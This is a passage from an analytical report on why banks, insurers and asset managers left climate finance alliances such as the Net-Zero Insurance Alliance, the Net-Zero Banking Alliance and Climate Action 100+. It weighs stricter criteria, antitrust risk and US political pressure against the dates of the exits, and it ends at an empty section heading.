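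The revised text kept much of the substance. Members still had to phase out financing for new unabated fossil fuel assets, and coal was still named. Thomas Hale, co-chair of the expert group, told Energy Monitor (2022) that lawyers had helped make the wording "ironclad against threats" while keeping the substance close to the science. The main change was that each member would decide for itself how to comply, which weakens any charge that competitors had agreed to act together.

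The campaign made another concession that month when it announced in Race to Zero and Race to Resilience's *Taking Stock of Progress* (2022) that it would no longer review the criteria every year. It still expected all 11,309 members to show by June 2023 that they met the criteria. But Capital Monitor reported that by October the campaign had delayed the planned compliance mechanism to wait for advice on whether the mechanism would break US competition law.

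That month Tracey McDermott, a Standard Chartered executive who chaired the steering group of the Net Zero Banking Alliance (NZBA), wrote to its 119 member banks. In the letter, which the NZBA published, she said that Race to Zero "does not have the ability to impose requirements" on the alliance or its members. The NZBA would consider the new criteria independently and decide under its own rules whether to change its guidelines.

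Ben Caldecott, a sustainable finance researcher at Oxford, pointed out that the NZBA's place in GFANZ still depended on Race to Zero. The campaign could not rewrite the banks' guidelines, as McDermott said, but its experts could have found them inadequate, and the NZBA might then have lost its place.

On 27 October GFANZ removed that risk by making partnership with Race to Zero optional. All seven alliances were still partners, but any of them could now leave the campaign and stay in GFANZ. In a report the following month, GFANZ added that members would "unilaterally" decide how far to adopt its recommendations, according to American Banker's *Pushback from U.S. banks softens GFANZ climate rules*.

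The three banks stayed in the NZBA for about two more years. But as in the ten-firm illustration, an early concession can keep members who are close to leaving, whether their reason is the cost of the criteria or political pressure.

### The banks' three objections

Some banks objected to the substance. According to Energy Monitor, the NZBA had no firm policy on new fossil fuel investment, whereas the asset owners' alliance had already barred its members from financing additional fossil fuel infrastructure. Banks therefore had further to go than the pension funds and insurers in that alliance, and they appear to have complained the most. According to figures in GlobalCapital, the 14 banks that each provided more than $20 billion to the fossil fuel industry in 2016 provided a total of $431 billion that year and $414 billion in 2021, a fall of only 4 percent. To halve the 2016 figure by 2030,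 they would have had to cut by 7 percent every year from 2022. Lending in dollars is only a rough guide to emissions, but for banks that had cut so little, cost alone was a good reason to resist a phase-out.

The legal objection was that banks could be accused of anti-competitive coordination if they all stopped financing, say, new gas infrastructure. Paddy McCully of Reclaim Finance, a critic of the banks, told GlobalCapital that US institutions feared antitrust actions from Republican attorneys general, which would be a nuisance "even if they didn't have any merit". A bank could therefore want to avoid the criteria even if its lawyers expected to win in court.

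Other bankers objected to being bound by rules that someone else could change. A spokesperson for a large international bank told Capital Monitor that the issue was largely Race to Zero's "opaque governance". An expert panel had made a decision on its own that applied to alliances whose members had no voice in it. The spokesperson accepted that criteria would improve gradually but not "moving goalposts without our consultation". A London banker said his institution hadn't known about Race to Zero's role in GFANZ, and that lenders would not have joined had they known they would have no say.

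The claim of ignorance is hard to accept in full. Race to Zero had said in 2021 that it would review its criteria every year, and people in GFANZ's working groups told Capital Monitor that the partner alliances had helped set the new criteria. A climate consultant also doubted that multinational banks would join a UN-backed alliance without understanding what it meant. McCully, however, says the banks didn't read the small print because in 2021 Race to Zero was an obscure body of mainly cities and progressive businesses. Someone close to the campaign conceded that it needed to be "more consultative".

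Even a bank that had read every page could reasonably object to an open-ended commitment. The firms in the ten-firm illustration know their costs, but a bank that lets someone else change the criteria must consider what they might cost next year. It could refuse even if this year's criteria cost it nothing. This may be why banks protested changes that Fischer thought their alliance's rules already largely covered.

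The objections to the commitments' substance, to outside control and to legal risk overlap. A senior representative of a US bank told Capital Monitor that banks couldn't let "third parties" commit them to things that were unrealistic or that they couldn't deliver, and called this "a huge litigation risk". The legal risk extends beyond antitrust, since a company that publicly adopts a target and misses it may face claims that it misled investors. Industry participants also mentioned the climate disclosure rules that the US securities regulator was then preparing.

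Race to Zero revised its coal wording in September, before GFANZ separated from the campaign, so the original wording was probably not the only problem. Energy Monitor found the reason for the separation unclear. The banks may have objected to the revised guide because it still required members to phase out finance for new unabated fossil fuel assets. They may also have wanted to prevent any outside body from threatening their place in GFANZ. The legal threat had also grown, because 19 state attorneys general announced investigations of six US banks in October. The dates fit all three explanations, and more than one could be true.

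A source familiar with GFANZ's thinking told GlobalCapital that the group's original design had not taken enough account of financial regulation. The change would let members use the best of Race to Zero's work while meeting their legal obligations. Carney publicly cited antitrust concerns.

In BankTrack's *GFANZ 'quiet quits' the UN's Race to Zero Campaign* (2022), four campaign groups compared the annual reports of the Glasgow Financial Alliance for Net Zero (GFANZ). In 2021 GFANZ wrote that all its members "must align with the Race to Zero criteria". A year later it only listed the campaign among the bodies it would engage with, and its press release did not mention the change. Critics blamed the change on pressure from Wall Street banks.

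The legal explanation is plausible for the US banks. It explains less well why the change also released alliances whose members had few complaints, such as the asset owners' alliance. But the critics have no direct evidence that the banks' legal worries were a pretext. Whatever the motive, GFANZ had given up what McCully considered its main source of rigour.

### The second phase of Climate Action 100+

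Unlike members of the NZBA, members of Climate Action 100+ agree to press other companies to change, by meeting managers and voting at shareholder meetings. Investors call this engagement or stewardship. The group started in 2017 with 225 investors and had more than 700, responsible for $68 trillion in assets, by the time it published its new terms (Climate Action 100+, 2023). It originally asked roughly 170 heavy emitters to improve their boards' oversight of climate risk, cut emissions across the value chain and disclose more.

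Climate Action 100+ consulted its members in 2022 and announced a second phase on 8 June 2023, to run until 2030. It described this phase as "markedly shifting the focus" from disclosure to carrying out climate transition plans, which companies would be asked to both disclose and implement (Climate Action 100+ (2023)). In a new statement, signatories said they would encourage the companies they invest in to work toward halving global emissions by 2030 and reaching net zero by 2050. The statement covered holders of debt as well as shares.

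Investors that led the engagement with a company took on the most extra work. They now had to write an annual plan with objectives, a schedule and ways to escalate if the company didn't respond, and then review the results. The group also expected investors that engaged with companies to disclose how they voted on resolutions it had flagged, "where appropriate and allowable by jurisdiction".

Formally, none of this required members to act together. The same document opens with a long disclaimer that signatories make their own voting and investment decisions and must avoid coordination that affects competition. The main dispute therefore became whether the second phase created a new obligation or only spelled out an old one, much as with Race to Zero.

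BlackRock concluded that the second phase of Climate Action 100+ imposed a new obligation. In a letter to the steering committee on 2 February 2024, BlackRock (2024) wrote that this phase asked signatories to commit to using clients' assets to pursue emissions cuts. It said that because of the changes in strategy, its US parent company would stop being a signatory and BlackRock International would take over its participation. Signatories had until June 2024 to accept the new terms. In a public statement on 15 February, BlackRock (2024) added that making the commitment across all its assets "would raise legal considerations, particularly in the U.S."

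State Street's asset management arm left the same day. It said the latest requirements were "not consistent with our independent approach" to voting and engagement, according to Bloomberg Law's *State Street Withdraws From $68 Trillion Climate Investing Group* (2024). Two years earlier, however, State Street (2022) had written that the group's goals were "consistent with what State Street has advocated for" in its own talks with companies. The group's terms had changed in between, which partly supports State Street's explanation, but so had the politics.

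JPMorgan's asset manager also quit on 15 February. Jessop and Kerber (2024), in *JPMorgan, State Street Quit Climate Group, BlackRock Steps Back*, calculated that its departure, State Street's exit and BlackRock's transfer together removed nearly $14 trillion from the effort. The bond manager PIMCO followed on 16 February. The evidence that the second phase drove out JPMorgan's asset manager and PIMCO is weaker. It rests on the timing and on what BlackRock's chief executive, Larry Fink, said about why US firms in general were leaving.

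Fink's account comes from an internal email at CalSTRS, the pension fund for California's teachers. The Texas Public Policy Foundation, a conservative think tank, hosts the email online. Christopher Ailman, then CalSTRS's chief investment officer, spoke to Fink on 16 February and summarised the call for colleagues (CalSTRS's *BLACKROCK & others out of CA 100+* (2024)). According to Ailman, Fink said that a new requirement for firms to pledge certain actions together violated US antitrust law. The firms had argued with the group "back and forth for months", but it still demanded the pledge, which left them "no choice but to withdraw as US firms". Fink predicted that virtually all US firms would leave once their lawyers had read the terms.

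The email is second-hand and may not be exact. Ailman dates the proposal to October 2023, although the group had published its terms in June. Ballotpedia's *Climate Action 100+* reports that the group still had over 600 signatories in April 2025, so its total membership didn't collapse. But that total includes investors from many countries, which makes it a poor test of a prediction about US firms.

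Climate Action 100+ denied that it had changed course. In a statement on 26 February, it said it had asked companies from the start to cut emissions, and that asking them to deal with their risks was a "natural progression" once they had disclosed them (Climate Action 100+ (2024)). Sixty investors had joined since the second phase began. New York City's comptroller, who oversees the city's pension funds, said the managers who left were "caving to climate deniers", according to Gerut (2024), *After Larry Fink and Jamie Dimon firms bail on climate group*.

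In both disputes, the objectors may have been reacting partly to the explicit wording. Each member can privately interpret an implied goal, and an opponent has little to quote. Once the goal is in a signed statement, a state attorney general can cite it in a complaint. Clearer rules can therefore increase a member's legal exposure even if they hardly change what the member has to do.

### What the dates can and cannot prove

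The order of events can rule out some causes of an exit, such as a rule proposed only afterward, and make others more likely. The new terms of Climate Action 100+ were probably one trigger for BlackRock's exit. BlackRock stayed for about 18 months after the attorneys general wrote to it in August 2022, so political pressure at its 2022 level had not been enough to drive it out. It left after the terms changed, four months before it would have had to accept them.

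The new terms also weren't enough on their own to make investors leave. They applied to more than 700 investors, yet the prominent departures of February 2024 were all American. BlackRock's case is especially informative because its US parent left while its international business stayed under the same terms, which shows that the terms were acceptable in at least some places. BlackRock attributed the difference to US law and to the fact that most of its clients with net-zero targets were with the international business.

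BlackRock International's decision to stay is limited evidence that it accepted the stricter terms, because it attached conditions to its membership. It would pursue decarbonisation only for clients who had asked for it, and would share only public information about its engagement and voting. This weakens the comparison, but the two cases still fit the ten-firm illustration, in which a firm that could have borne either a tighter rule or a political penalty leaves when it faces both.

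Public dates can also be misleading. The GFANZ leaders softened their coal statement a week before newspapers reported the banks' threats, but the banks had probably been complaining in private for some time, since GlobalCapital describes reports of their discontent over the summer. Similarly, the order in which the four asset managers went public is weak evidence of who influenced whom, because Fink said that JPMorgan had decided to leave a week before the announcements.

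Companies' stated reasons fill some of the gaps, but lawyers care how a company words them. A firm accused of colluding with its rivals will want to describe its exit as an independent decision, and State Street's statement stressed independence. Blaming new requirements is also safer than blaming the group's original purpose, because it implies that the firm's earlier membership was lawful. An asset manager that admitted yielding to politicians would annoy clients who care about the climate, and one that called the commitment too expensive would invite questions about whether it ever meant to keep it.

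Political audiences also paid attention to how companies worded their exits. In March 2024 a group of state financial officials, some of them representing State Street's clients, quoted the firm's exit statement back to it (Utah State Treasurer, *State Street's continuing demonstration of anti-fiduciary business practices*, 2024). They welcomed the departure, then pressed the firm to go further.

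The stated reasons may still have been true. Fink gave Ailman much the same legal explanation in private that BlackRock gave in public, which is some evidence for it. But Ailman was the investment chief of a pension fund whose staff described their own climate approach as "ambitious", so Fink had good reason to present the exit to him as unavoidable.

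## Case record of the Net-Zero Insurance Alliance

The Net-Zero Insurance Alliance (NZIA) shrank from 30 members to 14 in about ten weeks in the spring of 2023. It had published its first detailed requirements that January, with a first deadline in July. US state officials threatened legal action between those dates. The stricter criteria and the political pressure overlapped in time, but most exits have exact dates, which rules out some explanations.

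### The protocol of January 2023

Eight European companies founded the alliance in July 2021: Allianz, Aviva, AXA, Generali, Munich Re, SCOR, Swiss Re and Zurich. Membership peaked at 30 in March 2023, but no US insurer joined, according to Rives and Barrett (2023). Members committed to bringing their underwriting portfolios to net zero by 2050. Underwriting is deciding which risks to insure and on what terms, so the commitment covered the emissions of an insurer's customers. Many members also belonged to the Net-Zero Asset Owner Alliance, which covers the emissions of the companies its members invest in.

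For its first 18 months the NZIA had a goal for 2050 but no rules for interim targets. It published those rules, the Target-Setting Protocol, on 17 January 2023. According to UNEP FI's *Launch of NZIA Target-Setting Protocol Version 1.0* (2023), existing members had to set and disclose at least one target by 31 July 2023, and one in each of three categories by 31 July 2024. The most detailed summary of the categories comes from opponents of the alliance, in a letter that the Kentucky Attorney General (2023) published:

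- Emissions reduction: cut the emissions associated with the insurer's policies by 34 to 60 percent by 2030, or follow a net-zero path sector by sector.
- Engagement: raise the share of clients with science-based targets to 100 percent by 2040, or press selected clients to adopt transition plans.
- Insuring the transition: increase the share of business that covers climate solutions.

The protocol required little at first. An insurer could meet the 2023 deadline with an engagement target alone and put off any emissions-reduction target until the following summer. The protocol was also "comply-or-explain", so a member could depart from it by giving reasons. Campaigners thought the protocol too weak. According to Eco-Business' *Insurance industry net-zero protocol launched at Davos opens door to greenwashing*, they pointed out that an insurer could count an oil company's operational emissions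 and ignore the much larger emissions from burning the oil. The minimum cut of 34 percent was also below the 50 percent that Race to Zero called for.

Fourteen chief executives praised the protocol in the alliance's press release. Hannover Re's chief executive said that "we will achieve the best results by teaming up as an industry", and his company left three months later. By early June, half of the 14 companies had left. Praise in a press release is weak evidence of what a company privately thinks of its obligations, but several of these companies had helped to write the protocol, and Swiss Re had led the working group.

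### Thirty members to fourteen

The table combines membership counts and exit dates from Rives and Barrett, Dyson (2023), Hammel (2023) and other press reports.

| Date in 2023 | Event | Members afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 31 March | Munich Re leaves | 29 |
| Early April | Zurich leaves | 28 |
| Mid-April | Hannover Re leaves and Beneva, a Canadian insurer, joins | 28 |
| 15 May | 23 state attorneys general send their letter | 28 |
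| 22 May | Swiss Re leaves | 27 |
| 25 May | AXA, SCOR, Allianz and Sompo leave | 23 |
| 26 to 30 May | Lloyd's of London, QBE, Mapfre, Tokio Marine, MS&AD and Catalana Occidente leave | 17 |
| By 7 June | Samsung Fire & Marine, Beazley and Matmut leave | 14 |

The first three exits came at least a month before the letter, so it can't have caused them. They came after the protocol, the first by ten weeks, which fits the idea that stricter requirements drove companies out. But of the three companies, only Munich Re cited antitrust risk. Zurich said it wanted to focus its resources on helping customers with their transition, and Hannover Re gave no reason, according to Dyson (2023).

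Munich Re warned of antitrust risks when the alliance was being formed in 2021, before the protocol existed, according to people familiar with the talks cited in *More Insurers Weigh Joint Strategy to Climate Change* (Marsh, 2023). Swiss Re, AXA and Allianz shared the concern, and the founders insisted that the alliance hire lawyers. The early warning makes it less likely that Munich Re invented the reason as it left, but it doesn't explain why the company stayed for almost two years before leaving.

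By March 2023, the protocol had turned a distant common goal into common types of target with common dates, which gave antitrust lawyers more to object to. In 2022, Republican senators had also announced plans to fight "ESG collusion", and at the end of that year House Republicans opened an investigation into climate alliances. So even the early exits followed both political pressure and tighter rules.

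The cost of complying is a less convincing motive for Munich Re. According to ESG Today, it had announced in October 2022 that it would stop insuring new oil and gas projects. The protocol also allowed it to choose its own methods. There is too little evidence to judge whether cost was a motive for Zurich and Hannover Re.

### After the letter

The attorneys general argued that the members' joint targets might amount to an illegal boycott and might also break state insurance laws. They asked each insurer for details of its communications with other members and with American companies. No members had left in the month before the letter, but twelve left in the 18 days after it. The protocol's requirements didn't change in that time. An insurer that didn't want to publish a target would have had to leave or explain itself by the approaching July deadline, but the deadline alone doesn't account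 for so many leaving in the last ten days of May.

The founders' statements before the letter help to separate its effect from doubts they already had. In late April, Dyson asked the six remaining founders about their plans. Allianz and Swiss Re were "monitoring" the situation and SCOR was reviewing its membership, so these three might have left by July even without the letter. Aviva, Generali and AXA said they remained committed. AXA, which chaired the alliance, left ten days after the letter. Its exit is the best single piece of evidence that the letter drove out a company that had meant to stay, although Swiss Re's departure three days earlier may also have influenced AXA.

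As more insurers left, the remaining members were unnerved that some of the leavers had assurances from lawyers that they weren't breaking US antitrust law, and that others had hardly any US business, Wilkes (2023) reports in *Breakup of Insurers’ Climate Coalition Driven by U.S. Regulation Fears*. Membership had become less valuable after the best-known companies left, as in the ten-firm illustration, and this explains these exits better than fear of a lawsuit does.

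The early exits also strengthened the political case against the NZIA. The attorneys general cited the departures of Munich Re and Zurich as signs that insurers were "realizing just how problematic membership in these groups can be". They drew most of the rest of their argument about the NZIA from its protocol, which they cited page by page. They quoted its "comply-or-explain" rule to rebut the statement in the protocol that it was non-binding.

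In the four months when members had the protocol but no letter, three of 30 left. In the 23 days after the letter, 14 of 28 left. This suggests that the letter mattered far more, but we can't tell how much each contributed. The alliance might have survived either one alone. The protocol was already in force when the letter arrived, so we don't know how many members would have left because of the letter alone. We also don't know how many would have left because of the protocol alone, since the July deadline had not arrived.

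### US business among leavers and stayers

If legal and political pressure from the United States drove the exits, the insurers that left should have had more business there than those that stayed. The UN Environment Programme (UNEP), which convened the alliance, is often cited for this view, but its statement is weaker. UNEP said that some members, particularly those with significant US business, had decided "to either remain or withdraw" in light of discussions in the United States (UNEP FI's *Public statement by the United Nations Environment Programme*). ESG Today's *Insurers Exit Net Zero Insurance Alliance as U.S. Political Pressure Builds* paraphrases UNEP as saying that the leavers were particularly those with significant US exposure.

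The figures for the first leavers support the stronger version. In 2022 Munich Re earned 43 percent of its property and casualty reinsurance premiums in the United States. Zurich earned 48.5 percent of its property and casualty premiums in North America, and Hannover Re earned 43 percent of its property and casualty reinsurance premiums there. AXA, Mapfre, Tokio Marine and Sompo also had sizeable US businesses, according to Wilkes.

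PIRA Inc's *Who continue to be members of Net-Zero Insurance Alliance* lists 17 members remaining at the end of May, including a Dutch cooperative (Achmea), a Canadian mutual (Beneva), the insurance arm of an Italian bank (Intesa Sanpaolo Vita) and a Korean life insurer (Shinhan Life). Most of these appear to sell mainly in their home countries. But Dyson gives no US premium shares for the insurers that stayed, so their US exposure can't be properly compared with that of the insurers that left. Some insurers with very little US exposure also left late, which makes the difference between the two groups less clear.

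US exposure is also correlated with size and type of business. The leavers included the world's largest reinsurers and Lloyd's, which insure industrial risks all over the world, while life insurers cover few such risks. The companies with the most to fear from US officials were therefore probably also those for which an underwriting target would have cost most. Separating the two effects would require a group of large industrial insurers with little US business, and the alliance had few of those.

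The asset owner alliance offers a better comparison because many of the same companies belonged to both. The attorneys general attacked both alliances in the same letter. The asset owner alliance's targets were at least as demanding, requiring emissions cuts of 22 to 32 percent by 2025 and 40 to 60 percent by 2030. Yet *ESG-Bashing Triggers More Defections From Insurer Climate Group* (Marsh, 2023) reports that most of the insurers that left the NZIA pointed out that they were staying in the asset owner alliance. Allianz even chaired it. Neither a general dislike of climate targets nor a general fear of Republican politicians can explain why these insurers left one alliance and stayed in the other.

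Munich Re cited market share, saying that the asset owners held a smaller part of the world's assets, which made the antitrust risk "significantly lower". NZIA members had accounted for about 15 percent of the world's premiums. State regulation is another possible reason. Two industry sources and a former regulator told Wilkes that insurers were easier to frighten because US states regulate them directly, while large banks and asset managers answer mainly to federal regulators. Cost could also have been a factor, since an insurer can replace a bond more easily than a customer.

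Curtis Ravenel, an adviser to GFANZ, accepted that the attorneys general were exploiting their authority over insurers and didn't expect other alliances to lose many members. His prediction held for about 18 months, until US banks began to leave their alliance. State regulation may explain why insurers left first, but alliances can evidently lose members without it.

### The targets that leavers kept

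All the insurers that had left by 25 May said they would keep pursuing climate goals. Sompo called its net-zero commitment "solid and unchanged", and Mapfre kept its 2050 goal. The Spanish group Catalana Occidente went further and promised to set "progressive and science-based targets" and report on them regularly.

Promises like these are easy to make on the day of an exit. SCOR and AXA provided better evidence. SCOR announced new restrictions on insuring oil, gas and coal on the day it left. Wilkes (2023) reports in *UN Climate Alliance Scraps Emissions Rules for Insurers After Exodus* that AXA published its first emissions targets for its insurance portfolio at the end of June, about a month before the alliance's deadline. A company that left to avoid setting a target is unlikely to have published one five weeks after leaving. AXA's targets may have been easier than the protocol's, though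 the protocol was also lenient about what counted.

These two companies probably objected to making the commitment jointly. Most of the others promised only to continue, which fits either a legal motive or relief at losing a deadline.

### Relaxation and replacement

On 5 July 2023, UNEP announced that the alliance's 12 remaining members had "no obligation to set or publish targets". Each company would decide whether to set a target, which method to use and when to publish it. The protocol became a voluntary guide that non-members could also use. Insure Our Future, a campaign against insurance for new fossil fuel projects, said the change reduced the alliance to an "empty shell" (Insure Our Future's *Dropping the obligation to set emission reduction targets*).

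The change removed the compliance burden and much of the antitrust exposure at the same time, so we can't tell from its results which had mattered more. It came too late to win back the large insurers. Jessop (2024) reports in *Global Insurers’ Climate Alliance Relaunches After Member Exodus* that some companies still found membership prescriptive and worried about US state regulators. Eleven members remained at the last count before the alliance closed (Insurance Insider's *FIT for purpose*). Exits had nearly stopped, but the companies most likely to leave had already done so.

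UNEP closed the alliance on 25 April 2024 and opened the Forum for Insurance Transition to Net Zero the same day. Participants don't have to set targets or report on them annually. Jessop reports that UNEP expects them to adopt four Principles for Sustainable Insurance, which concern processes such as building frameworks to measure emissions. UNEP chairs the forum, whereas AXA chaired the NZIA, and lawyers from three firms advise on antitrust and other matters. The forum consults two outside groups, one of 16 insurance regulators and one of 11 research and civil society organisations (UNEP FI's *New UN multistakeholder forum to drive progress on the insurance transition* (2024)).

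Butch Bacani, the UNEP official who chairs the new forum, told Dyson (2024) that the NZIA had complied with antitrust rules but that the forum's mix of participants made it "even safer". He also described a move away from insurers regulating themselves, with the forum working with outside standard setters such as the SBTi and with supervisors who could write net-zero practices into regulation. The forum's first publication, in November 2024, was a guide to transition plans for insurers.

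Bacani said the forum was five times larger than the NZIA had been at its launch. That figure counts all 46 organisations in the forum, only 19 of which were insurers. Ten of the 19 had been among the 17 companies still in the NZIA at the end of May 2023, including Beazley, which left the alliance in early June and later joined the forum. None of the 14 companies that had left the NZIA by the end of May joined the forum at its launch. The forum required no targets, so strict criteria can't have kept them out. They may still have feared attention from US officials, or seen little to gain from joining a group that required so little and didn't include their largest competitors.

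## Case records of the banking and asset manager alliances

The Net-Zero Banking Alliance (NZBA) lasted about 17 months longer than the insurers' alliance. Its members tightened their rules in March 2024. Large banks left after Donald Trump won the US presidency, and more left after members relaxed the rules in April 2025, so this case comes closer than the others to a test of whether strict criteria drove companies out. The Net Zero Asset Managers initiative (NZAM) lost many of its largest US members but reopened in February 2026 on easier terms.

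### Growth and the 2024 guidelines

The alliance's 43 founding banks came from 23 countries and held $28.5 trillion in assets (UNEP, 2021). Three months later it had 53 members with almost a quarter of the world's banking assets (UNEP FI, 2021). It had 144 members in October 2024. Membership peaked at nearly 150, according to an AFP report in Terra Daily.

The 18- and 36-month deadlines for members' targets were comply-or-explain, as in the insurers' protocol. The founders had promised to review the rules at least every three years, so the 2024 revision came on schedule. It needed a turnout of more than half the members and the support of two-thirds of the votes cast, and comfortably passed both thresholds, according to UNEP FI's *NZBA member banks vote in favour of adopting updated guidelines* (2024).

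The main addition was capital markets business, or helping companies issue bonds and shares. A bank that lends $200 million to a power company keeps the loan and counts a share of the company's emissions. If the bank arranges a $200 million bond and sells it to pension funds instead, it holds nothing afterward. The original rules did not require a target for such deals, although they were the largest source of attributable emissions for some members. NZBA's *Guidelines for Climate Target Setting for Banks* (2024) gave members until 1 November 2025 to include them. The change mattered most to banks that arrange many bond and share issues, such as the big Wall Street banks.

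The guidelines encouraged banks to have a third party check their progress reports but did not require it. According to a footnote, "science-based" did not mean validated by a third party, so members did not have to submit their targets to a body such as the SBTi. BankTrack, which campaigns on bank lending, complained in *New guidelines for Net-Zero Banking Alliance* (2024) that the new rules still left banks too much latitude.

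### The first bank to leave

GLS Bank, a German ethical bank and founding member, left almost two years before any of the large US banks. It decided to leave in January 2023 because some large members were still financing new fossil fuel projects in Africa, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Wall Street's CO2 agenda drives green bank to quit alliance*. Capital Monitor reports that GLS gave this reason when a journalist asked and issued no public statement, so it doesn't seem to have left for the publicity.

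In March 2023, other green banks similarly criticised the NZBA for declining to set binding limits on fossil fuel finance, and one called the decision "incompatible with net zero", according to Cadwalader's *Green Banks Express Frustration After Net-Zero Banking Alliance Declines to Impose Restrictions* (2023).

The theory section predicted that companies leaving in protest would do so after an alliance relaxed its rules. GLS left even though the alliance had relaxed nothing and had only stopped short of adopting a stricter rule, a few months after three US banks reportedly threatened to quit over one. Keeping the rules easy enough for reluctant members can therefore drive away the most committed ones, though in this case the alliance lost only one small bank.

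### The exits after the US election

Goldman Sachs left in December 2024. Wells Fargo, Citigroup and Bank of America followed later that month, and Morgan Stanley and JPMorgan Chase left in the first week of January, according to *Zeroing Out* (Grogan-Fenn, 2025). Canada's six largest banks were out by the end of January, and some Japanese lenders also left.

The US and Canadian departures removed 22 percent of the alliance's assets, according to ABN AMRO's *What does the NZBA exodus tell us about banks’ climate ambitions?* (2025), though these dozen banks made up about 8 percent of its members.

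The timing suggests that the six US banks left for political reasons. All six stayed through the nearly eight months between the vote on the 2024 guidelines and the election, then left in the two months after it. The capital markets deadline may have contributed, since a bank that intended to meet it would have had to start work in 2025. But the deadline was still about ten months away when the last bank left, and a bank leaving only because of it could have waited until much closer to November.

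Leaving also had an immediate benefit. In 2023 the Texas attorney general, Ken Paxton, began reviewing whether member banks were violating a state law against public contracts with firms that boycott oil and gas. *US banks withdraw from global climate alliance* (Knight, 2025) reports that his office closed its reviews of Wells Fargo, Bank of America, JPMorgan and Morgan Stanley after the exits. Banks could therefore escape a penalty by leaving, as with the political penalty in the ten-firm illustration. But they had stayed for a year or more while under review, so the reviews alone weren't enough to make them leave. The election probably made banks expect worse, including from federal officials.

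ABN AMRO, itself a member, puts more weight on profit. It acknowledges that the reason for the exits is unclear, but argues that Trump's policies made fossil fuel projects more attractive and clean energy less so. The banks left before he took office, so they would have had to anticipate the change. On this account, keeping a climate commitment became more expensive because the business it ruled out had become more valuable, even though the alliance's rules were the same as before the election.

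This explanation doesn't fit neatly under any of the three candidate causes. It involves a higher cost of compliance, as tighter criteria do, but the timing follows elections, as it does with legal pressure. It also implies that the banks would want to change their lending, whereas a bank worried only about antitrust law could leave the alliance and keep lending as before.

### What happened to the leavers' targets

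Several of the banks that left did weaken their own commitments. Wells Fargo, RBC and Scotiabank withdrew their sector-specific emissions targets, according to an annual assessment by the TPI Global Climate Transition Centre at the London School of Economics, reported in Asianet Newsable's *Major Banks Scale Back Climate Pledges* (2026). JPMorgan and Goldman Sachs dropped their rules against financing coal and Arctic projects and now review such deals case by case, according to a report by campaign groups summarised in Common Dreams' *Voluntary Pledges 'Aren’t Working,' Report Shows* (2026). The same groups judged that 12 of the 15 North American banks they covered no longer had any meaningful fossil fuel commitments.

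Unlike the banks, insurers such as AXA and SCOR published new targets or restrictions when they left their alliance. The banks appear to have left more to escape the cost of the commitments than to escape a joint promise.

Political pressure could have produced the same result, though. The Texas law concerns boycotts of oil and gas, and a bank's refusal to finance Arctic drilling fits that description at least as well as membership in a UN-backed alliance. A bank that wanted to satisfy Paxton had reason to drop both. The alliance's rules probably had little effect on the decision to drop the refusal, because a bank that had already left no longer had to follow them.

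Target-setting had also peaked before the exits. The TPI Centre dates the peak to 2022 and 2023, when the big banks were all still members. European banks scored best in its assessment, partly because EU rules require them to disclose financed emissions. So if European banks that stayed in the alliance longer have better targets today, the reason may be regulation rather than membership.

### The relaxation of April 2025

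On 15 April 2025 the Net Zero Banking Alliance (NZBA) announced that its members had voted "overwhelmingly" for looser terms after a year-long review, according to Global Trade Review's *Net Zero Banking Alliance backpedals on climate goals*. The new text replaced "guidelines" with "guidance" and almost every "shall" with "should". The table compares the 2024 text with NZBA's *Guidance for Climate Target Setting for Banks* (2025).

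| Provision | April 2024 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Status | Mandatory unless the bank explains why not | Recommended |
| Temperature goal | 1.5°C at a minimum | Well below 2°C, striving for 1.5°C |
| First milestone | 2030 or sooner | 2030 or five years ahead, whichever is later |
| Scenarios | Little or no overshoot of 1.5°C | In line with the Paris Agreement, with allowance for regional policy |
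| Capital markets business | In all targets by 1 November 2025 | Recommended, with no date |
| Outside check of progress reports | Encouraged | Recommended |

The wording on outside checks became slightly stronger when the rules became optional. The new guidance also let any member request an independent review of whether it was following the key recommendations, though a bank would presumably request one only if it expected to pass.

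The vote is evidence that the old rules were a burden even to banks that stayed, because the US and Canadian banks had left by April. Some of the remaining banks may have hoped to win them back, but the review had begun months before the first big US bank left. The alliance's chair told Reuters that the new rules reflected the slow pace of change in the real economy (Furness (2025), in *Net Zero Banking Alliance drops 1.5 target*).

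A fixed target gets harder to meet when emissions across the economy fall more slowly than the target requires. Suppose a bank's clients emitted 100 units in 2020 and its target for 2030 is 50. At the start, their emissions need to fall by 5 units a year. If they are still at 95 in 2025, they need to fall by 9 units a year from then on. The bank can drop clients and lose their business, or miss the target and invite accusations of greenwashing. Criteria can therefore become harder to meet between revisions, which a timeline of rule changes won't show.

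None of the six US banks came back after the alliance relaxed its rules. When it closed, its only US members were Amalgamated Bank, Climate First Bank and Areti Bank, according to Trellis' *Net Zero Banking Alliance folds, marking a new phase for climate finance* (2025). This is only weak evidence against strict rules being the main reason for leaving, because the big US banks had already gone when the rules were relaxed, as in the ten-firm illustration.

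HSBC, Barclays and UBS are more informative because they stayed through the stricter rules and the US exits, then left after the terms eased. HSBC left in July 2025, and Barclays and UBS left in August. By then they could choose a less demanding temperature path and had no capital markets deadline to meet, so the burden of meeting the criteria is a poor explanation for their exits.

The banks' stated reasons suggest that membership was no longer very useful to them. HSBC's *Statement on the Net Zero Banking Alliance* (2025) said that the alliance had helped banks establish their initial approach to targets and that, with this foundation in place, HSBC had decided to withdraw "like many of our global peers". The bank kept its ambition of net zero by 2050 and remained involved with GFANZ. UBS said that it had built up its own expertise since joining. Both reasons are plausible, since the alliance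 published its guidance and a bank could use it without being a member. They are also diplomatic reasons to give for leaving. All three banks do business in the United States and could have had the same political worries as their American rivals without mentioning them.

The relaxation may have made membership less valuable. Triodos, a Dutch bank specialising in sustainable lending, left on the day of the announcement. It said members had voted to lower the alliance's ambition and loosen its requirements, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Triodos Bank exits NZBA over weakened climate goals* (2025). Triodos had also criticised the earlier rules but thought the 2024 revision had partly fixed them. Because Triodos left right after a relaxation, it fits the theory section's description of a protest exit better than GLS does.

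Few banks followed Triodos out of the alliance. Impact Investor's *Triodos leaves global climate alliance of banks* (2025) reports that the three largest Dutch banks, Rabobank, ABN AMRO and ING, all stayed. The alliance lost hardly any assets when Triodos and GLS left, but it lost two banks that outsiders could have cited as proof that membership meant something.

The SBTi kept the 1.5°C goal in the draft of its updated corporate standard, according to ESG Dive. It could keep the goal, which the banks' own alliance gave up, because it doesn't need its companies' votes to set criteria.

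### The vote to end membership

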